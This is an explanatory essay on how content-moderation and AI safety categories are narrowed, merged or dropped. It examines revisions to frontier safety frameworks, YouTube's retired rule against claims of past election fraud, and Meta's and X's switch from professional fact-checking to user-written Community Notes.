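# Why AI safety categories get retired, and what that shows about the stability of specifications

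## What a safety category is and how one is retired

Social media platforms and AI companies publish lists of the harms they forbid, filter out or test for, such as hate speech, malware, child sexual abuse material and false information about voting. Companies add entries, reword them, move them to other documents and sometimes drop them. A reader who has only the current version cannot tell what used to be there. This history matters to anyone who writes rules for AI systems and wants those rules to last.

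A safety category is a named kind of harm that people or systems must forbid, filter, test for or report under a company's rules, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) or a law. It has four parts: a name, a definition, a test or threshold for deciding when something counts, and a required response.

All four appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document in which the maker of ChatGPT sets out how it handles the most dangerous abilities of its models. One entry has the name "Biological and Chemical". Its definition is a model's ability to speed up and widen access to biological and chemical research. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then apply security controls of a set standard, and must have safeguards against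 misuse in place before it releases the model. (These details belong to version 2, of April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).)

Any part of a category can change while its name stays the same. Suppose a chatbot company has a category called counterfeit medicine, which covers text that helps someone make or sell fake drugs. A classifier, which is a program that sorts text under labels, scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the company blocks every reply above 0.6. In spring the company cuts "make" from the definition. In summer it raises the cut-off to 0.9, and in autumn it stops blocking replies and adds a warning instead. The company's website still lists counterfeit medicine as a category, but the company now only adds a warning to replies that score above 0.9 for helping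 someone sell fake drugs.

Real thresholds loosen in a similar way. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that was "substantially accelerating" research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version kept the phrase but replaced the number and dates with "historical rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI developers revise their safety frameworks, points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

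### Where categories live and who can change them

Categories live in five kinds of document, and the power to change them differs from one to the next.

Platform guidelines are the rules on what users may post. No law in the United States prescribes what content a platform may permit, so each company has written its own rules, as Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) point out in *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet*. The company can also rewrite them when it likes. *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time* (Dubois and Reepschlager, 2024), a study of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, describes companies' choices about these rules as often opaque and open to change with little notice. However, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about any significant change to their terms (text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art.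 11 — 48)*).

Usage policies govern what customers may do with an AI product. They bind customers because developers write them into terms of service or model licences. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Twenty-six of the policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and nine named political content. Developers alone decide which uses to prohibit, and they rarely explain how they enforce the prohibitions. China is a partial exception because official guidance of February 2024 specifies 31 risks that developers must prohibit, and a company there cannot drop those by itself. Licences can also spread a developer's prohibitions well beyond its own models. More than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the licence of Meta's Llama 2, including its list of prohibited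 uses.

A hazard taxonomy is the numbered list of harms that a safety classifier or benchmark uses to sort text. Whoever maintains the classifier or benchmark, whether one company or a committee drawn from many, can change the list. The change affects other developers only when they adopt the new version, so the old and new lists can be in use at the same time.

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each proposed change and makes a recommendation, but it cannot block the change. The chief executive or a designee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require companies to disclose changes, but not to get permission first. California requires large developers to review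 their frameworks every year and to publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The full text of the law is in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Companies that sign the EU code must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog.

A behaviour specification states how an AI model itself should act, and developers use it to train and evaluate the model. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Klyman calls these documents model behaviour policies and notes that they generally cover more than usage policies do. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not stop customers from generating rude text. A developer can rewrite its specification at any time, but this does not change a model already trained on the old version.

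One company may list the same harm in several of these documents, with a different definition and duty in each. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, meaning the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behaviour. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI warns in the new one that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A claim that OpenAI has a given category therefore needs to specify the document.

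### Six forms of retirement

A retirement is any change that ends or reduces a category's force. It can take six forms:

- Deletion removes the entry and puts nothing in its place.
- Narrowing keeps the entry but lets more through, by way of a smaller definition or a higher threshold. The imaginary company's spring and summer changes were both of this sort.
- Merging folds the entry into a broader one. Counterfeit medicine becomes an example under "fraud", and nobody measures it separately any more.
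- Relocation moves the entry to another document, often with weaker duties attached.
- Demotion leaves the entry in the same document with a lower rank or a lighter response, such as a warning where there used to be a block.
- Non-enforcement leaves the text alone while the people or systems behind it stop acting on it.

Comparing two versions of a document shows every form of retirement except non-enforcement, because detecting that requires records of what a company did. The EU makes large platforms file a record of each moderation decision in a public database, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) used 1.58 billion of these records, from eight platforms, to audit moderation around an election. An earlier study, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025), found no significant change in the volume of moderation during the 2024 European Parliament election, although the average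 delay before a platform acted rose on every platform it studied except X and LinkedIn. The platforms write these records themselves, and the total volume could stay flat even if one category lost reviewers while another gained some.

Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frontier safety frameworks, which gives a rough measure of how often revisions loosen commitments. Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The same revisions added 173 new commitments, so the documents grew. Zhu's coding rules tilt the result slightly towards weakening, because a commitment that tightened in one respect and loosened in another counts as weakened, but the share is still 70% without those mixed cases. A commitment is a smaller unit than a category, so these figures do not count retired categories.

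A correction is a change in which a company drops a rule because the rule was wrong or did no good, such as a ban on a medical claim that later turns out to be true, or a filter that removes thousands of posts without reducing the harm. In the published text, a correction can look exactly like a retirement. Telling them apart requires evidence that the error or failure existed, preferably from before the decision, and some sign that the company still cares about the underlying harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in the middle of the study. They write that without change logs or rationales, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. A fair number of changes should probably be labeled "unknown".

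Specification stability is how far a rule keeps its meaning and force when the pressures on its author change. Rewording a rule doesn't necessarily make it unstable, but a rule can become unstable with its text unchanged if staff stop applying it. While everyone with power over the author is content with a rule, nobody learns whether it would last if they turned against it.

### Four drivers and the evidence for each

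A driver is a pressure that may explain a retirement. Four come up repeatedly: political pressure (from governments, parties, campaigners and the press), cost, legal exposure and measurement difficulty.

| Driver | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | The change follows an election, a threat or a hearing, with no new data in between; the rule survives in countries without that pressure | The company had planned the change earlier; equally contested categories survive the same pressure |
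| Cost | Spending on reviewers or tests falls at the same time; the most labour-intensive categories go first | The replacement costs as much; the category cost almost nothing to keep |
| Legal exposure | The change tracks a ruling or the starting date of a law, and stops at that law's border | The company makes the same change where the law did not move, or against the law's direction |
| Measurement difficulty | Error rates are high, or trained raters disagree about what counts | A working test exists when the category goes; the company keeps others that are just as hard to measure |

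Timing is the easiest of these to establish, but it is also the easiest to read too much into. On 14 March 2019 Facebook withdrew five options that had let advertisers target Americans by ideology, from "very conservative" to "very liberal". Barrett and Kreiss (2019), in *Platform transience*, noticed only because they had open draft campaigns that used the options, and they could find no announcement. They suspect that years of hostile scrutiny led to the decision, but say they cannot know. Comparing countries is often the best way to check a political explanation, but it did not help here because the options also disappeared from German and Chilean accounts. For future work they recommend process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events behind a decision, along with comparisons across platforms and countries and archived copies of pages.

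Cost includes lost income as well as wages. In the economic model of *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), platforms funded by advertising are more likely to moderate than subscription platforms, but subscription platforms that do moderate do so more aggressively. An advertising platform that retires a category may therefore save on reviewers but risk losing advertisers, and its staffing budget would show only the savings.

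Legal exposure can encourage a company to keep a rule or to drop it, since a law may punish either choice. Disclosure laws also give developers some reason to publish vaguer commitments, because they must answer for what they publish. The evidence so far is thin. Zhu split the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's law took effect, and found weakening shares of 78% across the three revisions before that date and 72% across the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to support a causal claim in either direction.

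Some companies write measurement difficulty into their own rules as a reason to retire a category. OpenAI measures its Tracked Categories for each covered deployment and requires safeguards for them. A capability must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category, one of which is that someone can build an evaluation that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. This criterion is relevant to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

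The drivers also affect one another. A harm that is hard to measure needs more reviewers, which costs more, and a rule that produces many errors gives politicians more to complain about. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where two drivers predict different outcomes. For example, a company that fears a particular government has a strong reason to keep its reviewers in one country and dismiss them in another, which a company trying to save money would have little reason to do.

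### Why a stated reason is not proof

A company's own explanation of a change is first-hand evidence of why it was made. A false explanation can also carry legal risk, because California bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But the company chooses which changes to explain, and which of several true reasons to give.

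Zhu measured how much such accounts leave out. Across eight revisions that came with some explanation, a reader of the explanation alone could not have identified 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. For about half of those, the developer had named the general class of commitment that changed. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). If naming the class counts as disclosure, the gap nearly closes (33% against 30%), so companies seem to describe weakened commitments vaguely more than they omit them. Even Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its framework, which ran to more than 14,000 words and defended at length the decision to drop its promises to pause unilaterally, omitted 58 of the revision's 86 changes or mentioned only their class. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu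 coded independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

A reason for retiring a category can also be true without being the deciding one. One can test this by considering how else the company would act if that reason were decisive. A company that drops a category because nobody can measure it should also be uneasy about its other unmeasurable categories, and should have complained about the problem before the change became convenient.

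Such checks depend on dated copies that the company does not control. The Platform Governance Archive at the University of Bremen keeps past policies of major platforms and generative AI services. The Open Terms Archive publishes memos on individual changes. For example, *YouTube allows claims of fraud in Brazilian elections* (Duong, 2025) describes a change to YouTube's rule against false claims about past elections.

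### Why elections are the main test

Election rules suit this kind of inquiry because a researcher can place each change before or after a known voting day. The rules are also public, and journalists and archivists watch them closely. They are contested, and a change of government can reverse the pressure on a rule's author within months while the harm stays much the same, which is close to a natural experiment in specification stability.

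The content is also hard to judge. *There is No Universal Election Integrity Playbook for Platforms* (Corbeil and Ferentinos, 2026) notes that where voting rules differ between jurisdictions, information that is accurate in one place may mislead people in another. It also describes a video from October 2024, viewed 6.1 million times on TikTok, in which a Kentucky voting machine seemed to change a voter's choice from Donald Trump to Kamala Harris. Officials found no evidence of vote switching, and the voter ultimately cast a ballot that matched her choices. The podcaster Joe Rogan reposted the clip on X and asked whether it showed a broken machine or fraud. A rule against false claims does not obviously cover his post, because he asked a question.

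All four drivers can affect an election rule at once, which makes it a severe but unrepresentative test of a specification's stability. Any conclusion drawn from the election cases has to be checked against categories such as weapons and child abuse, where almost nobody with influence over the specification's author wants the rule removed.

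## YouTube's rule against false claims about past elections

In December 2020 YouTube began removing videos claiming that fraud had decided that year's US presidential election. It stopped in June 2023, and by August 2025 it had deleted the last explicit wording of the rule, which by then gave only a Brazilian election as an example. Researchers measured what happened after the rule began and after it ended in the United States, so YouTube's reasons can be compared with some data.

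### A rule that waited for the result

YouTube already banned claims that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of a "historical" US presidential election. It did not apply this ban to the 2020 election while officials were still finalising the count. The safe harbour deadline, by which states are meant to settle disputes over their results, fell on 8 December 2020. The next day, YouTube said in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) that it would remove any newly uploaded video that made such a claim about 2020, for example by saying that a candidate had won because of widespread software glitches. News coverage and commentary could stay up if they gave enough context.

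Waiting gave reviewers an official result to check videos against, but the new rule missed the busiest weeks because it did not cover anything uploaded before 9 December. Videos supporting the idea of fraud drew more than 137 million views in the week of 3 November, according to a study cited in the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*.

By 2023 the rule had grown to cover false claims that widespread fraud, errors or glitches had occurred in certain past elections, whether or not they had changed the outcome. It also applied to Germany's 2021 election and Brazil's presidential elections of 2014, 2018 and 2022, according to WHYY's *YouTube will no longer take down false claims about U.S. elections* (2023). Facebook and Twitter had only promised to label such claims. Twitter stopped labelling them in early 2022 and Facebook cut back that year, but YouTube was still removing them during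 the 2022 midterm elections. Love (2023) notes in *YouTube does an about-face on election denial videos* that the company took down more than 10,000 midterm-related videos under its election and other rules, some of them for claims about 2020.

### The reasons YouTube gave in 2023

On 2 June 2023 YouTube stopped applying the rule to US presidential elections. It explained in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) that although removing the videos did curb some misinformation, it could also have "the unintended effect of curtailing political speech ...".

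The only figure YouTube offered on the rule's effects was "tens of thousands" of removed videos, which shows that the rule took down a lot of speech, as intended. Evidence of unintended damage might be the share of removals that YouTube reversed on appeal, or the number of removed videos that turned out to be reporting or honest argument, but YouTube published neither. It also gave no estimate of the rule's effect on violence and no method for making one, though a good estimate would be hard to produce because political violence is rare and has many causes. When Axios asked how the company had reached its finding, a spokesperson pointed back to the statement (*Scoop*, 2023). Techdirt's *Possible Reasons Why YouTube Has Given Up Trying To Police 2020 Election* (2023) accepted that leaving such claims up could be reasonable policy, but criticized YouTube for asking people to trust it without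 seeing the data.

YouTube's reasons for the change also apply to countries that the change did not cover. If removing fraud claims restricts debate and prevents little harm, that is also an argument against the German and Brazilian parts of the rule, which YouTube kept for the time being. It may have judged the risk of violence to be higher there, but it mentioned neither country in its announcement, though it did mention that the 2024 campaigns were under way.

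The change applied only to US elections, which suggests American political pressure, and there was some. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had subpoenaed Google about content moderation on 15 February 2023, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe* (2025). Donald Trump was running for president again and still saying that he had lost the 2020 election because of fraud, so YouTube was removing a central claim of a leading candidate. Democrats objected only after the decision, when the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2023) wrote on 22 June to express "deep disappointment" at it. They were in the minority and could not issue subpoenas. All of this evidence is circumstantial, since no public document shows that Jordan's subpoena influenced the decision.

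Measurement difficulty is a weaker explanation for the change, because narrowing the rule probably made it harder to apply. YouTube now had to distinguish claims about past American elections, which it allowed, from claims that might discourage people from voting in the next one. The media researcher John Wihbey, quoted by Truth or Fiction, did not know how anyone could separate the two when the same rhetoric did both, and expected moderators to "tie themselves in knots".

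### Why the rules on how to vote stayed

YouTube kept several other election rules in June 2023. They prohibited:

- misleading people about when, where or how to vote, or about who is allowed to;
- false claims that could seriously put people off voting, such as the claim that postal votes are invalid;
- false claims about whether a candidate is eligible;
- encouraging others to interfere with democratic processes, for example by obstructing voting.

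The first of these is the easiest to defend. Suppose a video tells people in Ohio that they can vote by text message. A reviewer can look up the state's voting methods in a minute, and any two reviewers will reach the same answer. The harm is also direct, because anyone who believes the video may lose their vote. Political parties also have little reason to defend false information about how or when to vote.

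A claim of widespread fraud is harder to check, because the reviewer has to decide how much fraud counts as "widespread" and whether the speaker is asserting the claim, reporting it or only asking about it. But the 2020 claim had been checked very thoroughly. More than 80 judges had rejected it in over 60 lawsuits, according to Raskin (2025), a letter to YouTube from Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. YouTube also kept its rule on postal voting, which American politicians dispute just as fiercely. So being easy to check helps a rule survive, but whether a powerful person wants to make the forbidden claim probably matters at least as much.

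### What happened when the rule began and when it ended

Researchers at New York University studied the rule's introduction by sampling a random 10% of tweets and Facebook posts each day and examining the YouTube videos linked in them. In November 2020, videos alleging fraud made up about a third of all election-related video shares on Twitter. The share dropped sharply after 8 December and was below 20% by 21 December, according to The New York Times' *YouTube's stronger election misinformation policies had a spillover effect*. On Facebook, it fell from 18% to 4% by 7 January, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's Election Conspiracies Ban Slashed Spread Of Misinformation On Twitter And Facebook*. The study compared shares before and after the rule, so it can't show what would have happened without it. Megan Brown, who worked on the study, said interest might have faded anyway as Joe Biden's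 victory became more certain.

Pisharody, Norton and colleagues studied the end of the rule more carefully in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact* (2025). They tracked 11 outcomes on YouTube, Facebook, Telegram and Google around 2 June 2023. They first read 425 articles and posts to collect phrases that people use to deny an election result, such as "falsified voter registration". For the daily counts, they used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend to the days just before a change and another to the days just after, then measures the gap between them at the change. For searches, they used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the change.

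| Outcome | Estimated change after 2 June 2023 | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos per day matching denial phrases | −46 | p = 0.21 |
| YouTube channels per day posting them | −18 | p = 0.50 |
| Facebook posts per day containing denial phrases | +0.8 | p = 0.79 |
| Posts per day in 90 far-right and conspiracy groups on Telegram | −155 | p = 0.47 |
| Google searches for denial terms | −8.7% | 95% interval −24% to +13% |
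| YouTube searches for denial terms | +25% | 95% interval −17% to +155% |

None of these changes can be distinguished from chance at the usual threshold (p < 0.05). The only clear change in election-related content was a decline in discussion of election conspiracies on Telegram, which had begun before June.

The surge in fraud videos that critics had predicted did not appear in those months, at least not in public. The study is weaker evidence that nothing changed. The interval for YouTube searches is wide enough to include a doubling. The YouTube video searches stopped at the fifth page of results, which could have hidden some growth, and the search phrases do not distinguish videos that spread a claim from those that debunk it. The data cover only one to three months in a year without a national election.

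Pisharody and colleagues suggest several reasons why uploads did not rise. Banned creators had spent more than two years building audiences on other sites, and YouTube did not give them back their old accounts or videos. The remaining rules, as the researchers read them, also banned false claims about upcoming elections. If they are right, the old bans still had an effect after the rule ended, and the result is weak evidence of what would have happened without a rule in December 2020.

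The findings are compatible with YouTube's view that the rule was having little effect by 2023. But they came after the decision, so they cannot have been the basis for it. They also measure content and searches rather than violence. There is therefore no public evidence from before June 2023 that the change corrected a failed rule.

### The 2025 deletion, Alphabet's letter and the settlement

YouTube removed the rest of the rule's explicit text with less publicity. In a memo dated 28 August 2025, Duong recorded that the prohibition on false claims about the integrity of past elections was no longer in YouTube's guidelines. Brazil's presidential election was the last example listed, though earlier versions had also named American and German elections. The only explanation from YouTube that the memo cites dates from 2023 and concerned the United States.

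Less than a month later, on 23 September, lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee in response to its subpoenas. They promised that YouTube would offer a chance to return to all creators whose channels it had terminated for repeated violations of COVID-19 and election rules "that are no longer in effect". They also said YouTube would support free expression "no matter the political atmosphere", as quoted in CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* (2025).

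Jordan presented the letter as an admission of government censorship. The letter said that Biden administration officials had "pressed" the company to remove videos that broke no rule, and it called such pressure "unacceptable and wrong". But the passages quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025) concern videos about COVID-19, and they say that the company continued to develop and enforce its policies "independently". YouTube announced the election rule six weeks before Biden took office, so the rule cannot have begun under pressure from his administration.

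Raskin said the letter "reads like a coerced confession". He pointed out that the committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees, who faced criminal penalties for lying, and that none had described coercion by the Biden administration. The two accounts conflict less than he implies, since officials can press a company without coercing it. Lawfare interprets the letter as a record of pressure that the company resisted without suffering retaliation.

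On 29 September, six days after the letter, a court filing disclosed that YouTube would pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump brought in 2021 over the suspension of his account after the attack on the US Capitol. According to Axios' *YouTube to pay Trump $22 million for suspending his account* (2025), $22 million was for Trump and would go to a trust funding his White House ballroom, and $2.5 million was for the other plaintiffs. A hearing was due a week later. The settlement was not an admission of liability, and Google declined to say why it settled, according to an Associated Press report carried by First Amendment Watch. YouTube had already restored Trump's account in 2023.

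Political pressure is a more convincing explanation for the events of September 2025 than for the decision of June 2023. By 2025 the company was answering subpoenas from Congress and defending a lawsuit by the president. It was also offering to relax penalties it had kept for more than two years after dropping the American part of the rule. Raskin asked YouTube for its communications with the administration, which would be far better evidence of pressure than the timing is.

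The offer was limited. YouTube's *Second chances on YouTube* (2025), published in October, describes a pilot in which some creators can request a new channel one year after losing the old one. They start without their subscribers and must upload their old videos again, and YouTube considers each request individually. Creators can also appeal to restore an old channel, and YouTube judges appeals by its current rules, but they must appeal within a year of the termination. That deadline had passed for people whose channels YouTube terminated under the election rule, which it last enforced in 2023. Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes opened new channels before the pilot began, and YouTube promptly removed them, according to Blaze Media's *YouTube offers 'second chances' to banned creators* (2025). According to State AG Report's *Republican AGs Press Alphabet on YouTube Moderation Practices* (2026), 16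 Republican state attorneys general wrote to Alphabet in February 2026 that some creators were still suffering from the discontinued rules.

### Brazil's election of October 2026

Brazil held the first round of its next presidential election on 4 October 2026, about 13 months after the last explicit wording disappeared. YouTube was still working with the country's electoral court, the TSE, and in August the two launched a tool to protect candidates from deepfakes, according to DOL's *TSE e Google lançam ferramenta para combater mídias falsas nas eleições* (2026).

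Brazilian judges could order removals regardless of YouTube's guidelines. *Nunes Marques atende a Flávio e manda excluir fala de Lula* (Macia, 2026) reported on 30 September that the TSE's president, at the request of the candidate Flávio Bolsonaro, had ordered the deletion of a remark by President Lula about trickery in the "electoral court", on the grounds that it could incite supporters against the electoral authorities. YouTube's old rule might not have covered that remark, because the rule targeted false claims about particular past results. In October another judge ordered the removal of misleading audio about poll workers' votes from the channel Tropa do Flávio, but refused for the time being to take down the whole channel (Maia, 2026, *Cueva manda retirar áudio enganoso sobre voto de mesários*).

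Platforms did not always follow the court's rules either. In *Big techs descumprem regras eleitorais no dia da votação, diz estudo*, Cardoso (2026) reports that NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that YouTube and TikTok broke the rules by recommending candidates' videos on voting day, and that Google, Meta and Kwai carried irregular advertisements. In *Plataformas mantêm anúncios e recomendações políticas irregulares no dia da votação*, Melo (2026) describes advertisements that imitated the TSE and falsely told Brazilians that they could vote online, a claim that was easy to check.

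These cases do not show what YouTube did with fraud claims when no court intervened, so it is unclear how much the 2025 deletion changed for Brazilian viewers. The Brazilian courts' demands for removals are evidence against legal exposure in Brazil as the motive for the deletion, since a company worried mainly about those courts would have had little reason to drop the rule.

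## Meta and X replace professional fact-checking with user notes

While YouTube stopped forbidding one kind of false claim, X and Meta changed who decides whether a post is misleading. In the United States, both now rely on Community Notes, which are corrections that users write and rate. A false post that breaks no other rule stays up, and readers see a correction only if users who normally disagree with each other approve of it.

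### What X dropped from late 2022

Twitter never had a fact-checking programme like Meta's. Its own staff labelled or removed misleading posts under written rules. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and later renamed it X. On 23 November 2022, the company stopped enforcing its rule against misleading information about COVID-19 but left the rule's text online. It was unusually open about this, disclosing the change in a line on a policy page.

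In September 2023, a few weeks before a national referendum in Australia, the research group Reset.Tech Australia found that X had removed "politics" from the menu of reasons for reporting a post as misleading. Users in the European Union kept the option, probably because the Digital Services Act had started applying to the largest platforms there about a month earlier.

X told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety workforce, including contractors, by 30%, and its safety engineers by 80%. Musk had cut the whole company by about 80% around the same time, so the engineering cuts look like part of general cost-cutting. Cost explains the rule changes less well, because removing a menu option saves almost no money. When Musk confirmed in September 2023 that members of the election integrity team were gone, he accused the team of "undermining election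 integrity". A new owner's disagreement with the old rules doesn't quite fit any of the four drivers.

Twitter began testing the replacement, user notes, under the name Birdwatch in January 2021, before the cuts. Musk renamed the notes and extended them worldwide.

### What Meta changed on 7 January 2025

Meta paid independent organisations to review viral posts on Facebook and Instagram and rate their accuracy. It put warning labels on posts rated false and showed them to fewer people. Bickert (2022) counted more than 90 partner organisations worldwide in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*. Meta never removed a post because of a fact-check, and it exempted politicians, according to *The Great Retreat* (2026), a paper by EFCSN, the European network of fact-checkers.

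On 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced several changes:

- Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and said it would introduce user notes there.
- It narrowed its rules on hateful conduct. For example, users may now claim that gay or transgender people are mentally ill.
- It limited automated searches for violations to illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser violations it would usually wait for a user to report a post.

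Zuckerberg spoke of returning "to our roots around free expression", and Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, promised fewer restrictions on "topics that are part of mainstream discourse", Good Morning America reported. Zuckerberg also accused the fact-checkers of political bias. Meta complained about errors too, and for these it gave an estimate. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and one or two in every ten of those actions may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

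That error rate is serious and a good reason to restrain the automated systems. It has little to do with fact-checking, because fact-checkers' ratings led to labels and lower visibility rather than removals. Meta published no comparable error rate for the ratings.

Meta still removes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes, and *Community Notes PAO*, its page on the expansion of notes, describes this policy as unchanged. Like YouTube, Meta kept the rules most closely tied to voting.

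In March 2026, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would move enforcement against another category, "violence-inducing conspiracy networks", into its general policy on violence and incitement. It would now remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, when the content also carried signs of a threat. This change probably narrowed the category.

### How a user note gets shown

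The process at Meta has four steps, which the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* sets out. (The Board is the body that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions.)

1. A contributor writes a note proposing context for a post.
2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" or "not helpful" and pick a reason from a list.
3. An algorithm scores the note by whether enough contributors who usually disagree with each other, judging by their past ratings, have found it helpful.
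4. If the score passes a threshold and the note breaks none of Meta's rules, Meta publishes it.

X has published its algorithm, and Meta said it would start from the same code. In simplified form, the algorithm tries to predict every rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = *m* + *r* + *n* + (*a* × *b*)

Here *m* is a baseline for all ratings, *r* is how generous the rater is, and *n* is how helpful the note is. The rater's viewpoint is *a* and the note's viewpoint is *b*, both on a single scale. The algorithm finds the values that best fit the whole pattern of ratings, without being told who is on the left or the right, so raters who often agree end up close together on that scale. Only *n* counts towards publication, and the basic threshold in X's published version is 0.40.

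Suppose *m* is 0.3, all raters are equally generous (so *r* is 0), and each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Two notes each get 1,000 ratings, 900 of them helpful. Note A's 900 supporters are all at +1 and its 100 opponents are all at −1. The best fit gives Note A a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of only 0.2, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for its supporters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for its opponents. Note B was rated helpful by 90% of the raters at each viewpoint, so it has a viewpoint of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.6. X would show Note B but not Note A, although the two are equally popular.

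This design makes it hard for one camp to get notes published by sheer numbers. But because it measures agreement rather than truth, an accurate note about a stolen-election claim will stay hidden if most people on one side reject it. The Oversight Board adds that a single scale poorly models societies divided by religion, ethnicity, language and caste at once. In such societies, it says, a misleading note about a minority could pass because several majority groups agree on it.

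### How many notes appear, and what they do

About 10% of proposed notes on X are ever published (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). EFCSN, citing academic studies, reports that notes are even less likely to appear on posts about polarised topics and that contributors whose notes stay hidden tend to lose interest. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of X's data by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), traces these weaknesses to the same features that make notes credible.

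The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected a sample of 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election. X displayed no accurate note on 209 of them, or 74% (Ortutay, 2024, *X's crowd-sourced 'Community Notes' fact checks fail to address flood*). In the 2024 European Parliament election, fewer than 15% of the false posts that fact-checkers identified on X had a visible note, according to EFCSN.

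Meta's American programme started slowly, with only 900 notes becoming visible in the first six months. EFCSN compares this with some 35 million Facebook posts that Meta labelled in the EU over a similar period, though elsewhere the same paper gives about 25 million for the first half of 2025. Either figure exaggerates the gap in effort, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim. EFCSN also has an interest in the comparison, since Meta pays some of its members.

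By September 2026 Meta counted 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. It said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July, but Mündges points out that readers can learn little about effectiveness from Meta's figures. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

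When a note does appear, it seems to reduce sharing. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues compared posts on X that received a note with similar posts that did not. They estimated that reposts fell by nearly half after the note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had already happened.

Meta's fact-check labels also seem to discourage sharing. In the first half of 2025, 53% to 66% of EU users who tried to share a labelled post gave up after seeing the warning, depending on the country. The label's effect can't be measured without knowing how many people abandon a share when there is no warning. An academic study summarised by EFCSN found that the programme reduced the reach of misinformation and made users more likely to delete posts that fact-checkers had rated.

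User notes also draw on professional fact-checking. Fact-checking organisations were the third most cited source in notes proposed on X, and proposed notes that linked to the European network's members were twice as likely to win agreement. A company that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken its notes too.

### What Meta's own reports recorded

Meta publishes estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that go to material that breaks its rules. The table shows its figures for Facebook from just before the January 2025 changes onward. It also draws on Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

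| Quarter | Bullying and harassment | Violent and graphic content | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08% | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts; for violent content, also the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | little change | rose | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | rose | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers, which changed how they label samples |
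| Q4 2025 | little change | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | little change | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The early rise in bullying was small, and it left the figure below the 0.08–0.09% that Bickert reported for 2022. But the measured prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, which is easy to miss because each report compares only neighbouring periods. Meta blamed part of the early increase on its attempts to make fewer mistakes. The change in labelling accounts for an unknown part of the rest, so the true increase could be much smaller.

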